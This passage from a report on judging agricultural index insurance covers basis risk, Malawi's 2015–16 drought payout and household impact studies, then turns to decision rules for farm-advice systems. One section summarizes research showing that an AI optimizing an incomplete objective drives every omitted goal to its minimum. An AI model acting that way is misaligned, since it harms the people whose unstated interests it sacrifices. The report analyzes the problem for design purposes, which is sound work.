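| Bad, payout | 10% | $250 | $550 |
| Bad, no payout | 10% | $250 | $150 |

The certainty equivalents are:

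No insurance: 1 ÷ (0.8/1000 + 0.2/250) = $625

Perfect index: 1 ÷ (0.8/900 + 0.2/550) ≈ $798

Index that misses half the bad years: 1 ÷ (0.7/900 + 0.1/1300 + 0.1/550 + 0.1/150) ≈ $587

The policy is worth $173 a year to the household with a perfect index, but with the poor index it leaves the household worse off by the equivalent of $38 a year. Most of that loss comes from the one year in ten when the crop fails and no payout arrives, after the family has already spent $100 on the premium. The mistaken payouts return the same amount as the missed ones would have, but in years when the family needs the money much less.

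The policy starts to do harm once the index misses about 39 percent of bad years. The less risk-averse logarithmic utility function gives almost the same threshold. Price has a larger effect. With the −1/c function, the threshold falls from 50 percent at a premium of $80 to 29 percent at $120. Carter's own version, which uses a $120 premium and a different utility function, breaks even at a failure rate near 50 percent, which he says is not unusually high for rainfall contracts.

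### What the usual targets miss

The expected loss ratio is 80 percent for both the perfect index and the one that misses half the bad years, because the insurer pays out an average of $80 a year in either case. A low loss ratio is still a useful warning that a policy is overpriced, but a high one shows only that most of the premium goes back to farmers, not whether they receive it in bad years.

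Insurers and their modelers also judge an index by its average prediction error or its correlation with yields. Both measures can rank the worse model higher. Suppose yields are 2,000 kilograms per hectare in eight seasons out of ten and 500 in the other two, which are droughts, and the policy pays when the predicted yield is below 1,000. Model A predicts nine seasons exactly but predicts 1,100 in one of the droughts. Model B is off by 300 kilograms every season, too high as often as too low. Model A has the smaller average error and the higher correlation, but only Model B triggers a payout in both droughts.

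Model A triggers a payout in only one of the two droughts, while Model B does so in both, even though Model A has an average error of only 60 kilograms and its predictions correlate better with actual yields (0.96, compared with 0.89). Raising the trigger to 1,200 would correct the missed payout in this case, so a team should test the model and the trigger together. A correlation with the area's average yield can be even more misleading, because it doesn't measure how far individual farms' yields differ from that average.

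Sales are a poor target because a subsidy or a loan condition can raise them without improving the contract. Between 2005 and 2007, a scheme in Malawi required groundnut farmers to buy weather insurance to get a bank loan. Reeves reports that nine of the 1,707 farmers received payouts, which went straight to the bank. So few payouts might only mean that the rains were good, but all 1,707 policies counted as sales. *Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance* (Harrison, Ng and colleagues, 2016) found that the factors that increased purchases were not the ones that increased buyers' welfare.

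Even a poverty target can favor a bad policy. If the poverty line is $500, the household in the example is poor in 20 percent of years without insurance and in only 10 percent with the bad policy. A government that counted poor people would call this a success, although the remaining poor years are worse and the household would be better off uninsured. Clarke points out this flaw in headcount measures of poverty.

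### Why cautious farmers may refuse

In trials in two Indian states, only 5 to 10 percent of households bought rainfall insurance. The most risk-averse were especially unlikely to buy it, though economists had expected them to buy the most. Researchers often blamed distrust, poor understanding or a lack of cash, but Clarke shows that a well-informed farmer with enough money could also choose not to buy.

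His model has the same four types of year as the table above. Insurance lowers income in the worst type of year, from $250 to $150 in the example, so a farmer who cares only about the worst case should buy none at any price. A farmer who doesn't mind risk should also buy none if the premium exceeds the average payout. Farmers between these two extremes should buy less as basis risk rises.

In *Microinsurance Decisions*, Clarke and Kalani (2012) ran an experiment in Ethiopia whose results fit this pattern fairly well. Demand for index insurance was highest among people of middling wealth. They found no strong evidence that schooling or financial literacy increased demand, which counts against the idea that farmers refuse insurance mainly because they don't understand it.

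Clarke also derives a test that works for any degree of risk aversion. Nobody who dislikes risk should buy a policy if the premium is higher than the average payout in bad years. In the example, a policy fails this test once the index misses 75 percent of bad years. The test rules out only the worst contracts, and a policy that misses half the bad years would pass.

He applied the same reasoning to real weather policies for maize, sold in 31 subdistricts of a developing country he doesn't name. He compared 261 average harvests from 1999 to 2007 with what the policies would have paid. In the 13 worst harvests, payouts would have averaged 52 percent of the maximum, and in five of them the policy would have paid nothing. The average over all harvests was about 30 percent. A premium more than 1.75 times that overall average would therefore have cost farmers more than the average payout even in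 the 13 worst harvests.

A premium at that multiple means a loss ratio of 57 percent. Seven unsubsidized policies sold in India had multiples between 1.75 and 5.26. Clarke had no matching yield data for them, so they were bad purchases only if their basis risk was similar. But he used average yields for whole subdistricts, and individual farmers' losses probably matched the payouts even less well.

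### The Minimum Quality Standard

Carter and his colleagues at the AMA Innovation Lab, a research program at the University of California, Davis, propose a stricter test. A contract meets their Minimum Quality Standard if it raises the expected utility of farmers who pay its full market price. The lab's *A Minimum Quality Standard to Ensure Index Insurance Contracts Do No Harm* also recommends that donors and governments check that a subsidized policy does more good than giving farmers the same money in cash.

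The table applies each test to the worked example. Every row needs the data in the rows above it as well.

| Test | Additional data needed | Perfect index | Index that misses half the bad years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss ratio | Past index values, payout schedule and premium | 80% | 80% |
| Average payout in bad years per dollar of premium | Past losses on farms | $4, passes | $2, passes |
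| Value to a farmer who pays the premium, compared with $625 uninsured | Household income or consumption | $798, passes | $587, fails |
| Value of a free policy, compared with $770 from a yearly $100 in cash | None | $903, passes | $755, fails |

In the last row, a family given the poor policy for free is better off than with nothing and would probably say so in a survey, but it would still prefer the cash.

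Insurers and donors worried that this much data would be too expensive to collect, according to the AMA Innovation Lab's *What Should be the Minimum Quality Standard for an Agricultural Insurance Product?*. The lab replies that surveying about 600 households in Nepal cost about $15,000, or $25 each. That is a small expense for an insurer that plans to cover tens of thousands of farmers.

Finding enough bad years for the test is difficult. If one year in five is bad, a ten-year record contains only two on average and has an 11 percent chance of containing none. Surveying more farms helps with losses that differ between neighbors, but 600 households that lived through the same drought still add only one bad year to the record. A team should therefore report how the result would change if the index had missed one more bad year, and treat a narrow pass as a failure.

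An insurer also has little reason to pay for a test that might stop it from selling a policy. The lab wants independent certification, like the germination tests that many countries require for seed. A funder can get much the same protection by refusing to subsidize a policy until someone other than the seller has tested it.

### Malawi's drought policy of 2015–16

African Risk Capacity (ARC), an insurance pool set up by the African Union, sells drought policies to governments, which use the payouts for relief. Its model, Africa RiskView, estimates from satellite rainfall data whether a reference crop got enough water. It then estimates how many people a shortfall affects and what helping them would cost.

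Malawi paid $4.7 million for a policy that could pay up to $30 million for the 2015–16 season, according to e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the British government commissioned. The season alternated between heavy rain and long dry spells. In April 2016 the government declared a disaster in 24 of the country's 28 districts, and the World Bank estimated that over 6.7 million people were short of food. The model estimated that 20,594 people were affected, according to Reeves, below the 1.39 million needed for a payout.

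Malawi's technical team refused to sign the end-of-season report, and ARC sent researchers to find out what had happened. In a November 14, 2016 statement, African Risk Capacity (2016) blamed an outdated assumption. The model's reference crop was maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many farmers had switched to varieties that take 90. A long dry spell hit the faster maize at flowering, and the crop had no time to recover when the rain returned. When the model used the faster maize, the estimate rose to about 2 million people. ARC amended the policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million.

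African Risk Capacity's *Audited Financial Statements* (2021) record a debt to Malawi of $8,105,846 at the end of 2016. The money arrived in January 2017. ARC normally aims to pay within four weeks of the end of the growing season, which would have been around the end of May 2016.

The maize variety probably explains only part of the failure. e-Pact reports that a national survey for ARC found low yields for both slow- and fast-maturing varieties. About half the farmers surveyed thought high temperatures had damaged their crops directly, and the model didn't include temperature. Its developers have since considered adding it, along with the timing of dry spells. Floods the year before and rising food prices had also left people more vulnerable than the model allowed for.

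Malawi's payout covered only about 2 percent of the $395 million that the government estimated it needed for relief, and it came about eight months after the harvest failed. Yet the policy looks excellent when judged by its loss ratio for the year, because the payout was 172 percent of the premium. e-Pact still found some benefit, since the promise of money helped the government raise other funds sooner.

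A test on past seasons alone might not have caught the mistake. Reeves reports that ARC, in its interim analysis, traced the mistake to a focus on matching historical droughts instead of current farming. A model can fit old droughts well and still fail after farmers change their seed. An insurer should therefore ask a sample of farmers each year what they are planting, and rerun the contract with their answers.

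ActionAid opposes this kind of insurance in general and wanted the money to go to social protection and farming support. VOA reported that ARC rejected the report's findings. Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016–17, but it later bought another, which paid $11.2 million in August 2024 after a drought linked to El Niño, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

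### Ways to reduce basis risk

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Area-yield index | Weighing sample harvests in every zone, every season | Misses losses on single farms, and farmers might manipulate a small zone |
| Satellite index | Years of yield records to calibrate it, then little per farm | Can confuse crops, and goes out of date when farming changes |
| Index trained on farmer utility | The same records, plus household incomes | Depends on the assumed utility function, and can be hard to explain |
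| Photographs of fields | Phones, and people or software to judge the images | A farmer can photograph the worst corner or neglect the crop |
| Audits of disputed results | Field surveys, but only after a dispute | Slow, and invites more disputes |

An area-yield index covers pests and disease as well as drought, as long as they strike many farms at once. Its accuracy depends on the size of the zone. Shenoy and Korb modeled maize yields in Ghana from six years of district data in *The Market Potential for Area–Yield Crop Insurance*. They found that the index became less accurate than rainfall insurance once a zone held more than about 5,000 farmers, in a square about 34 kilometers across. Even 5,000 farmers should be too many to conspire to report a false harvest.

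The limit on zone size depends on how much of the variation in yields rainfall insurance covers. Shenoy and Korb take a correlation of 0.33 between rainfall and output to mean that it covers a third. If 0.33 is an ordinary correlation coefficient, the share is its square, only 11 percent, and considerably larger zones would also beat rainfall insurance.

Satellites can measure small zones without anyone weighing a harvest. Carter's team collected ten years of village yields from rice farmers in northern Tanzania and found that the best satellite predictor of those yields was an estimate of how much plant matter the fields produced. An index based on this estimate is much cheaper to run than one based on weighed harvests in each village, but it still needs yield records for calibration.

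Machine learning can go further and change what the index aims for. Developers usually train a model to predict yields and then write a payout schedule around its predictions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Weather Risk with a Neural Network-Based Index Insurance*, instead train a neural network to choose the payouts directly. In simplified form, it looks for the payout schedule that maximizes:

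average over past seasons of u(income − premium + payout given that season's weather)

This goal penalizes a missed drought far more than a small error in a good year, so the network would tend to choose Model B's payouts over Model A's. The researchers report lower basis risk, lower premiums and higher utility for farmers. Premiums could fall by 37%, according to AgTechNavigator's *AI-based weather insurance stands to lower farmer premiums 37%, say scientists* (2024).

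Smallholders may gain less from this method, because a network with many weather inputs needs long yield records, which few poor districts have. A network trained on only two or three droughts could fit the peculiarities of those years. The payouts may also look strange, because the best schedule can rise and fall as the index steadily worsens, as Zhang, Tan and Weng (2019) prove. A farmer who gets less money in a drier year than in a milder one will reasonably suspect a mistake. An insurer can require that payouts never fall as conditions worsen, though this loses some accuracy.

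Photographs bring back farm inspection at a low cost. A farmer photographs the same spot through the season, and an agronomist or an image model judges the damage. This can reveal hail, pests and flooding on a single farm, which no area index can. It also brings back the temptation to neglect an insured crop, so it probably works best as a supplement to an index.

Audits help most when an index has failed a whole district, as in Malawi, where ARC had no procedure for reviewing a decision. The German government, one of ARC's main backers, objected to setting a precedent for negotiating payouts after the fact, according to Reeves. This has some force, because an insurer can't price a policy whose terms are open to bargaining. The objection is much weaker if the contract states in advance who can ask for an audit, what evidence counts and how quickly the insurer has to answer.

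Even a small guarantee can make a poor contract worth buying. Clarke suggests paying the farmer something, even if only a refund of her premium, when she loses her crop and the index doesn't trigger a payout. In the worked example, this refund would raise the premium from $100 to about $114 at the same loss ratio. The farmer's certainty equivalent with the policy would rise from $587 to $687, compared with $625 without insurance.

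That figure leaves out the cost of checking who lost a crop. Clarke thinks village groups could do this cheaply, since neighbors usually know whose maize failed. The groups would need their own fund or a clear agreement with the insurer, because neighbors may be generous with someone else's money.

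## Judging insurance programs by what happens to households and land

An index can match past droughts well and still do little for the families who buy the policy. The payout may arrive late or go to a lender, or a farmer who feels protected may take too much risk. Researchers can only learn how a policy affects households by following them over time. *Impact evidence on agricultural insurance* (Wattel, Hossain et al., 2026) reviews 92 impact studies, of which 59 cover farmers' economic development, such as investment and income, 11 cover food security and 10 cover climate adaptation. The evidence of benefits is strongest for investment, productivity and steadier incomes, although some studies found no effect or harm. A program's results can differ across these measures, and its sales may not track any of them.

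### Why sales are a poor guide

Few farmers buy index insurance at full price. Kodama, Miura and Sakurai (2021), in *Basis Risk and Low Demand for Weather Index Insurance*, cite a review that puts the share at 6 to 18 percent. In the Indian trials where few households bought rainfall insurance, Cole, Giné and co-authors (2013) randomly varied the price, how much cash households had on hand, and whether a trusted local agent endorsed the seller. All three affected sales. They concluded that most households would not buy even if the policies paid back as large a share of premiums as American ones do.

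Distrust, lack of cash and a run of good weather can therefore all keep farmers from buying a good contract. Good weather matters because many farmers wait for proof that the insurer pays. In *Smallholder access to weather securities in India*, Ceballos, Manuel and colleagues (2015) offered soybean farmers in Madhya Pradesh a menu of simple policies, each with one flat payment. Only 6.9 percent bought one in 2011 and 4 percent in 2012. Farmers who had bought a policy and received a payout were much more likely to buy again, but seeing a neighbor receive one made no difference. Intensive training had no lasting effect on understanding or demand.

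Sales partly reflect a policy's quality. In Zambia, Kodama and colleagues compared the same households' purchases as the terms of a rainfall policy changed from year to year. When the chance of losing a crop and getting no payout fell by 5 percentage points, households bought 32 to 38 percent more units. But they had bought so few to begin with that this raised the insured share of their expected losses by less than 3 percentage points.

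Subsidies can inflate sales of a poor contract and can also make cover look more continuous than it is. Index-based livestock insurance pays herders in northern Kenya and southern Ethiopia when satellite images show that pasture is unusually poor. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers randomly gave some herders coupons for 10 to 60 percent off the premium. *Long-run Effects of Catastrophic Drought Insurance* (Barrett, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of the households bought a policy at least once in the six sales periods. Only 7 percent bought more than twice, and continuous cover in Kenya would have required three purchases.

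When insurance is compulsory or free, uptake doesn't measure demand. Kenya's government began buying livestock policies for vulnerable herders in 2015, but households generally didn't know whether they were covered. The program could count them as insured, and a payout would still have helped them, but people can't plan around a policy they don't know they have. Wattel and colleagues warn that compulsory cover raises uptake but may weaken the effect of insurance on farmers' decisions.

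### Investment and riskier crops

Many insurance programs aim to change farmers' investment decisions, because a farmer who fears drought may not risk money on fertilizer. Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2012), in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, tested this in northern Ghana by randomly offering farmers cash grants, rainfall insurance, or both. Insured farmers invested significantly more and made riskier production choices. The researchers concluded that risk limited investment more than lack of money did, since insured farmers found the money themselves.

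Ethiopian farmers responded differently. J-PAL reports that in a trial combining subsidized insurance with input loans, free insurance did not meaningfully increase spending on inputs such as fertilizer. *Uptake and Impact of Interlinked Index-Based Insurance With Credit and Agricultural Inputs* (2019) compares four packages in Ethiopia and finds that farmers invested significantly more, and produced more, only when they took up insurance, credit and inputs together. Lack of cash was probably a tighter limit in Ethiopia than in Ghana, so a team should find out what limits investment locally before expecting insurance to raise it.

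Higher investment is also a risky measure of success, because it may leave the farmer more dependent on the index. Suppose sorghum earns a family $300 in a normal year and $200 in a drought, while maize earns $500 and $50. With a policy that costs $50 and pays $200 in a drought, the family earns $450 from maize in a normal year and $200 in a drought, at least as much as from sorghum. But if the index misses the drought, the family is left with nothing. Until that happened, an evaluator who recorded only the switch to maize would count the family as a success.

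### Loans with insurance built in

Lenders can add insurance to a loan, so that a drought payout covers the debt. *Impact of Risk-Contingent Credit and Traditional Credit on Smallholders' Agricultural Investment* (Ndegwa, Shee and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with 1,053 households in Machakos County, Kenya. At the start, 42 percent of households were avoiding loans for fear of losing their collateral, while 11 percent wanted credit but had been refused it or offered too little. A better credit score could have helped the households that were refused or offered too little, but not those that never applied because they feared losing their collateral.

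The researchers randomly offered a third of the households an insured loan, a third an ordinary loan and the rest neither. Both loans came as vouchers worth up to 10,000 shillings (about $100) for farm inputs. About 32 percent of those offered a loan took it in the first round and 16 percent in the second. The table shows the estimated effects per acre on those who borrowed, with standard errors in brackets.

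| Outcome per acre | Comparison group | Effect of insured loan | Effect of ordinary loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on maize fertilizer | 1,724 shillings | +1,922 (373) | +742 (392) |
| Maize yield | 1,237 kg | −269 kg (251) | −554 kg (294) |
| Crop revenue | 17,887 shillings | −5,628 (4,332) | −3,644 (5,296) |

Borrowers with insured loans more than doubled their spending on fertilizer, but the trial found no increase in yield or revenue. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a revenue gain large enough to pay for the fertilizer. The 45 percent drop in yield with ordinary loans is also hard to take at face value, because farmers reported their own harvests and the pandemic forced the researchers to do the last survey by phone. Still, a funder who judged the insured loan by fertilizer spending alone would have assumed a benefit that the trial did not find.

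The insured loan was also more expensive. The bank charged 14 percent a year on both loans and added a 14 percent insurance premium to the insured one. After a full year, a farmer who took 10,000 shillings of inputs would have owed about 13,000 shillings with insurance and 11,400 without. 3ie (2025), a nonprofit that funds evaluations, suggests in a brief on this project that lenders consider such products as a way to offer cheaper and safer loans. The loans can become cheaper only if the lender passes on some of its savings from fewer defaults, which this bank did not do.

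The policy paid 300 shillings for each millimeter of rain below a trigger, an amount chosen to cover the loan principal in the worst case. A payout of that size can clear the debt but leaves nothing for food. Suppose a family owes $100, its crop fails, and it needs $60 to eat until the next harvest. If the $100 payout goes to the lender, the family still needs $60 for food. If the family receives the money first, it can buy food and repay $40, but it still owes $60.

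When the lender is paid first, the family's gain depends on what would have happened without insurance. If the bank would have taken a cow, the payout lets the family keep it. But if the bank would have written off the loan after a drought, the payout mostly protects the bank, and the family has paid for that protection. IPAR, a rural research institute in Senegal, describes a program there that aims both to compensate peanut farmers for lost harvests and to secure their lender's loans. One payout may be too small to do both. At the Kenyan premium rate, insuring the $60 of food as well would raise the premium from $14 to about $22.

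The benefit to lenders is fairly well established. Wattel and colleagues found clear evidence that insurance can protect loan portfolios, but also cases where defaults rose because farmers expected the insurance to settle their loans. Farmers are less likely to make that mistake if they know where the index stands. 3ie recommends sending them regular updates in simple pictures, for example by phone.

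### What families do after a drought

The first large test of livestock insurance came in 2011, when a severe drought in the Horn of Africa triggered a payout in northern Kenya. Janzen and Carter (2013), in *After the Drought*, studied how households coped. Wealthier households mostly sold assets, and insurance made them 96 percentage points less likely to do so. Poorer households mostly ate less, and insurance reduced their reliance on cutting meals by 49 percentage points. A 96-point drop is possible only if nearly all of the wealthier households would have sold assets without insurance, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

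These results reflect welfare much more directly than sales or investment do, and they show why the average can mislead. A survey of livestock sales alone would have missed most of the benefit to poor families, because they were protecting their meals.

A study that covers only a drought year leaves out what families gave up to pay the premiums. *The gendered impacts of index insurance on food consumption* (2023) reports that households in southern Ethiopia that had bought livestock insurance the previous season spent significantly less on food before the drought. A study that ended at that point would miss the benefits of the payout. A fair test has to cover both periods and weight them by how often droughts happen.

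### Ten years after livestock insurance

Most insurance studies end within three or four years. Barrett and colleagues returned to the livestock households in Kenya in 2020 and in Ethiopia in 2022, about ten years after the first survey, and found 82 percent of them. Because coupons were given out at random, the researchers could separate the effect of insurance from differences between families who chose to buy it and those who didn't. Each extra coupon in the first three sales periods raised the chance of buying insurance by about 12 percentage points.

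| Outcome about ten years later | Comparison group | Effect of having bought insurance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd size, in cattle of equal value | 14.3 | +3.3 | 8.9 |
| Yearly cash earnings | $530 | +$5 | $210 |
| Goats as a share of the herd's value | 28% | −23.5 points | 9.7 |
| Household members with the schooling expected for their age | 11.5% | +16.8 points | 8.4 |

The program had no detectable long-run effect on herds or cash income, but it increased schooling, which may have changed children's lives. This is probably because boys often herd goats, and families with fewer goats had less need for their sons' work. On several measures, the schooling gains were larger for boys.

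Herders may have sold goats to pay the premium, or may have needed fewer goats to sell in an emergency. They may also have felt safe enough to invest in cattle and camels. Barrett and colleagues can't rule out any of these explanations, but they attribute the effects to being insured rather than to the payouts. An evaluation based only on payouts would therefore have missed the main benefit.

Some caution is needed because the schooling estimate is only two standard errors from zero. The draft also reports that the share of children studying full-time rose from 23 to 70 percent, but this result is based on 376 Ethiopian households and disappears when the researchers account for neighbors' insurance. Financial Protection Forum's *Pilot to Scale* gives newer figures of 16 and 58 percent. In a later summary in *Work in Progress*, Noritomo, who co-wrote the study, attributes the effects to households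 that started with small herds. Such a large effect a decade after one or two years of cover would be surprising, though the smaller herds of goats make it more plausible.

Judged by sales instead, the program failed in the study areas, where insurers largely stopped selling the policy after 2015. It has since grown elsewhere. A successor project in four countries has reached more than 3.2 million herders, twice its target, with a package of savings accounts and livestock insurance, according to an article from the Financial Protection Forum. The article also reports that herders in the original study had limited knowledge of the contract, so reaching 3.2 million people does not necessarily mean that they feel protected.

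### Effects on crops and pasture

Insurance can harm land by making a damaging practice less risky for the farmer. In *Maladaptive outcomes of climate insurance in agriculture*, Müller, Johnson and Kreuer (2017) argue that evaluations have concentrated on economic results and neglected ecological and social ones. Insured farmers might plow land they would otherwise have left alone, replace several crops with one, or keep more animals than the pasture can feed. They might also stop contributing to the networks through which neighbors help each other after a bad year.

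This is a good list of harms to check for, but it isn't evidence that they usually happen. IDOS (2017), a German research institute, describes the review as an initial inventory of potential harms, drawn partly from simulations and evidence from rich countries. Müller and colleagues call the existing studies sparse and inconclusive. Nearly a decade later, Wattel and colleagues still found both good and bad environmental effects. Insurance led farmers to plant more land in some studies and less in others.

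In the Kenyan loan trial, borrowers used more fertilizer per acre but did not clearly plant more maize. The extra fertilizer probably doesn't threaten the soil where farmers use too little, but it could where they already use too much. The trial in Madhya Pradesh found weak signs that insured farmers planted hybrid seed on more land and tried new crops, but too few farmers had bought a policy for the researchers to be sure.

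The ten-year study offers only weak reassurance about pasture, because its estimate for herd size is so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from losing almost the whole herd to more than doubling it. The Financial Protection Forum reports that households with large herds significantly increased their cattle or camels. The effect on vegetation could be positive or negative, since goats and camels eat mostly shrubs and trees while cattle eat mostly grass.

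A household comparison also could not reveal overgrazing, because insured and uninsured neighbors use the same pasture. If insured herders damaged it, everyone's animals would suffer, and the difference between the two groups might be zero. To measure the damage, researchers would have to offer insurance in some grazing areas and not others, then compare ground cover after similar rainfall. They should look especially at droughts. The contract originally compensated herders for dead animals, but since 2015 it has aimed to pay early enough for them to buy fodder and water. That is better for the family, but it could also keep more animals on the pasture when the land is weakest.

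### Insurance compared with cash

A funder who subsidizes insurance could give families the money instead. *Cash transfers and index insurance* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2017) compares the effects of the two approaches on the same population in northern Kenya, where both kinds of program ran at the same time. Both helped the people who took part. The researchers' brief from the same year, *The Favorable Impacts of Index-Based Livestock Insurance*, rates the insurance substantially above unconditional cash transfers.

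Any such comparison depends on which costs the evaluator includes. Suppose designing an index and training agents costs $2 million, and each insured household costs another $15. The total cost per household is $215 with 10,000 households and $19 with 500,000. A government starting a program should use the full cost, but one deciding whether to expand an existing program should count only the additional cost. Wattel and colleagues found very few studies of cost-effectiveness, so the Kenyan result is weak evidence for a general rule.

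Cash helps in ordinary years, when a child may need medicine or school fees, while insurance delivers more money in a drought. If herders changed their decisions because they were insured, giving them the average payout in cash would not have the same effect. Barrett and colleagues also note that studies of cash transfers tend to find large early gains in assets that later fade.

### Late payouts in India's public scheme

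India's national crop insurance scheme, PMFBY, relies on large subsidies, and until 2020 farmers with crop loans had to enroll. Its huge number of applications is therefore weak evidence that farmers value the cover. Wattel and colleagues conclude that subsidies raise adoption but are expensive at scale, and that little is known about whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

Payouts under PMFBY have often come months late, partly because states were slow to supply yield data or their share of the premium. If a family has to borrow at 5 percent a month while it waits, a $200 payout that arrives six months after harvest is worth only as much as $149 paid at harvest.

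Technology-based yield estimates could shorten the wait, but blending them with field samples may not, because officials still have to finish the sampling. Suppose the threshold is 2,000 kilograms per hectare, field samples show 1,200, and the satellite model, which gets the minimum weight of 30 percent, shows 1,800. A farmer insured for $500 would get $200 based on the field samples alone and $155 based on the blend. The blend underpays her by $45 if the samples are accurate, but corrects part of an overpayment if the model is accurate.

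A state can check which is closer to the truth by weighing extra harvests in a random sample of villages, especially after a drought. It should also record the day the money reaches each farmer, and ask a sample of them whether they had sold an animal or taken out a loan by then.

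## Combining several goals in one decision rule

A team may care about income, risk and soil, but its system has to produce one recommendation. Pursuing only the most important goal is the easiest approach, but it often fails to achieve the others.

### Why leaving a goal out does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, always wants more of each, and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so reducing one makes room for more of another. The machine keeps going until it can't improve its objective any further.

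They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources for something in its objective, and score higher. They also prove that if trade-offs keep getting worse and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the person eventually ends up worse off than at the start, with no limit on the size of the loss.

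Suppose a family has 100 days of work to divide between this year's maize and soil care, such as hauling manure. If m days on maize and s days on soil care are worth 20√m + 10√s dollars to the family over time, an even split is worth $212. A system that scores only the maize harvest will move days from soil care to maize. The total peaks at $224 with 80 days on maize, so an evaluator who checked early would see a real improvement. At 100 days the total has fallen to $200, less than at the start.

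The assumptions fit some farm decisions better than others. Goals don't always compete, since better-timed fertilizer can both raise the harvest and save money. Losses are also limited. The family in the example, for instance, can't spend less than zero days on soil care, so it loses only $12 compared with the even split. But if food is cut to its minimum, a family without savings goes hungry.

The harm also depends on how easily farmers can disregard the system's output. A farmer can ignore a text message with advice to neglect her soil, and many farmers follow advice only in part. But a lender applies a credit cutoff to every applicant, so applicants can't ignore it.

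### Rewarding only the measurable task

Employers face the same problem with people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who may then spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and does some of the unmeasured task anyway, their formula for the best bonus comes down to:

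bonus per unit of measured work = value of that unit − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

Suppose a project pays field agents to register farmers for an app. Each registration is worth $3 to the project, and each follow-up visit, which nobody records, is worth $4. If an extra registration displaces half a visit, the best bonus is $1. If it displaces a whole visit, the formula gives −$1, so the project should pay no bonus. But if registering a farmer makes it easier to visit her neighbors, and so adds half a visit, the best bonus rises to $5.

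Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when a job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. They reach a similar result when the unmeasured task is looking after something valuable that the employer owns. A worker who owns it can safely be given much stronger incentives, because he bears the loss if he neglects it. On a farm, a one-season profit target is therefore more dangerous for a tenant's plot than for an owner's, provided the owner can see what the advice is doing to her soil.

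*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that it is routinely impossible to list everything that matters, for much the same reasons that no contract covers every eventuality. A team therefore can't rely on a complete list to avoid both problems. A good rule has to combine the goals the team knows about and limit the damage to the ones it forgot.

### Four designs and one example

Suppose a system can give a farmer one of three pieces of advice. All figures are per hectare per season, and worst-season profit is the average profit in the worst fifth of seasons (the CVaR).

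| Advice | Average profit | Worst-season profit | Nutrient balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | −$40 | −30 kg |
| B | $45 | $5 | −10 kg |
| C | $20 | $10 | +15 kg |

**A weighted sum** adds the goals into one score, as the credit rule that weighs a lender's profit against the borrower's benefit does:

score = profit + 0.2 × worst season + w × nutrient balance

This gives 52 − 30w for A, 46 − 10w for B and 22 + 15w for C. A has the highest value when w is below 0.3, B when w is between 0.3 and 0.96, and C when w is above 0.96.

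The weight w is a price in dollars per kilogram of nutrients, so a team can estimate it much like the soil's shadow price. If the nutrient is nitrogen at $2.50 a kilogram, setting w to the full replacement cost selects C. But soil releases its stored nitrogen slowly. If crops can use 3 percent of what remains each year and the farmer discounts at 10 percent a year, a stored kilogram is worth only about 23 percent as much as a bought one. Setting w to that lower value, $0.58, selects B.

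Small mistakes in a weighted sum are easy to miss. With w at 0.5, the rule picks B, but it picks A if a programmer enters the nutrient balance per acre instead of per hectare. A large average gain can also outweigh a disastrous loss in the sum. Advice that earned $150 on average, lost $300 in the worst seasons and left nutrients unchanged would score 90, far above the other three, although the family might not survive the loss.

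A weighted sum can also rule out a sensible compromise. If B earned $35 instead of $45, either A or C would score higher than B at every value of w.

**One goal with hard limits** avoids that. If the worst season must be at least $0 and the balance at least −15 kilograms, A fails both limits, and B wins because it earns more profit than C. B would still win if it earned only $35. Limits also stop a high average from making up for a disaster.

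The drawback is that a limit rejects small violations as firmly as large ones. Advice that earned $90 but lost $1 in the worst seasons would fail. Doing better than the limit requires also doesn't count in an option's favor. Small losses can accumulate too, since a nutrient balance of −15 kilograms every season adds up to a loss of 150 kilograms in ten years. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, gains on its objective can be real gains for the person. For nutrients, that means a limit of zero, which selects C and costs the farmer $25 a season compared with B. This approach also requires the team to know which attributes it has omitted.

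**A menu** gives the farmer all three options and lets her choose. She can weigh A's higher profit against B's safety more easily than she can judge a slow loss of nutrients. Nine numbers are a lot to take in over the phone, so some farmers may just take the first option. The team still decides what goes on the menu, and if the options differ only in fertilizer dose, no farmer can choose manure. The menu also lets the team blame the farmer for a bad result.

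**A system that asks when it is unsure** needs to estimate what the answer is worth. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a farmer's w being 0.1, 0.6 or 1.2. Without asking, its best choice is B, with an average score of 39.7. If it learns her w first, it can choose A, B or C accordingly and average 43. The answer is therefore worth $3.30, so the system should ask if she values the time and trouble of answering at less than that. If her w is already known to be between 0.3 and 0.96, no answer could change the advice.

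*To Measure or Not* (2025) applies similar reasoning to information about the crop. Its simulated wheat manager pays a cost whenever it measures leaf area or soil moisture, so it has to learn when measuring is worth the cost.

Asking farmers fails when the answers are poor, as they were when researchers asked Nigerian farmers about cash loans, so the system should ask about concrete choices. It also can't ask about a goal that nobody told it to consider. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that regularly revising the objective can guarantee improvement if the objective covers what the person currently cares about most, the system wastes nothing, and it makes only small changes between revisions. For farm advice, a team could ask farmers again each season and avoid large changes in between.

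### Rewards in crop simulators

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Since a real crop takes months, researchers usually train on simulated ones. Research on crop management has mainly pursued yield, according to *Current applications and potential future directions of reinforcement learning-based Digital Twins* (2024), but some rewards include several goals. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use a weighted sum:

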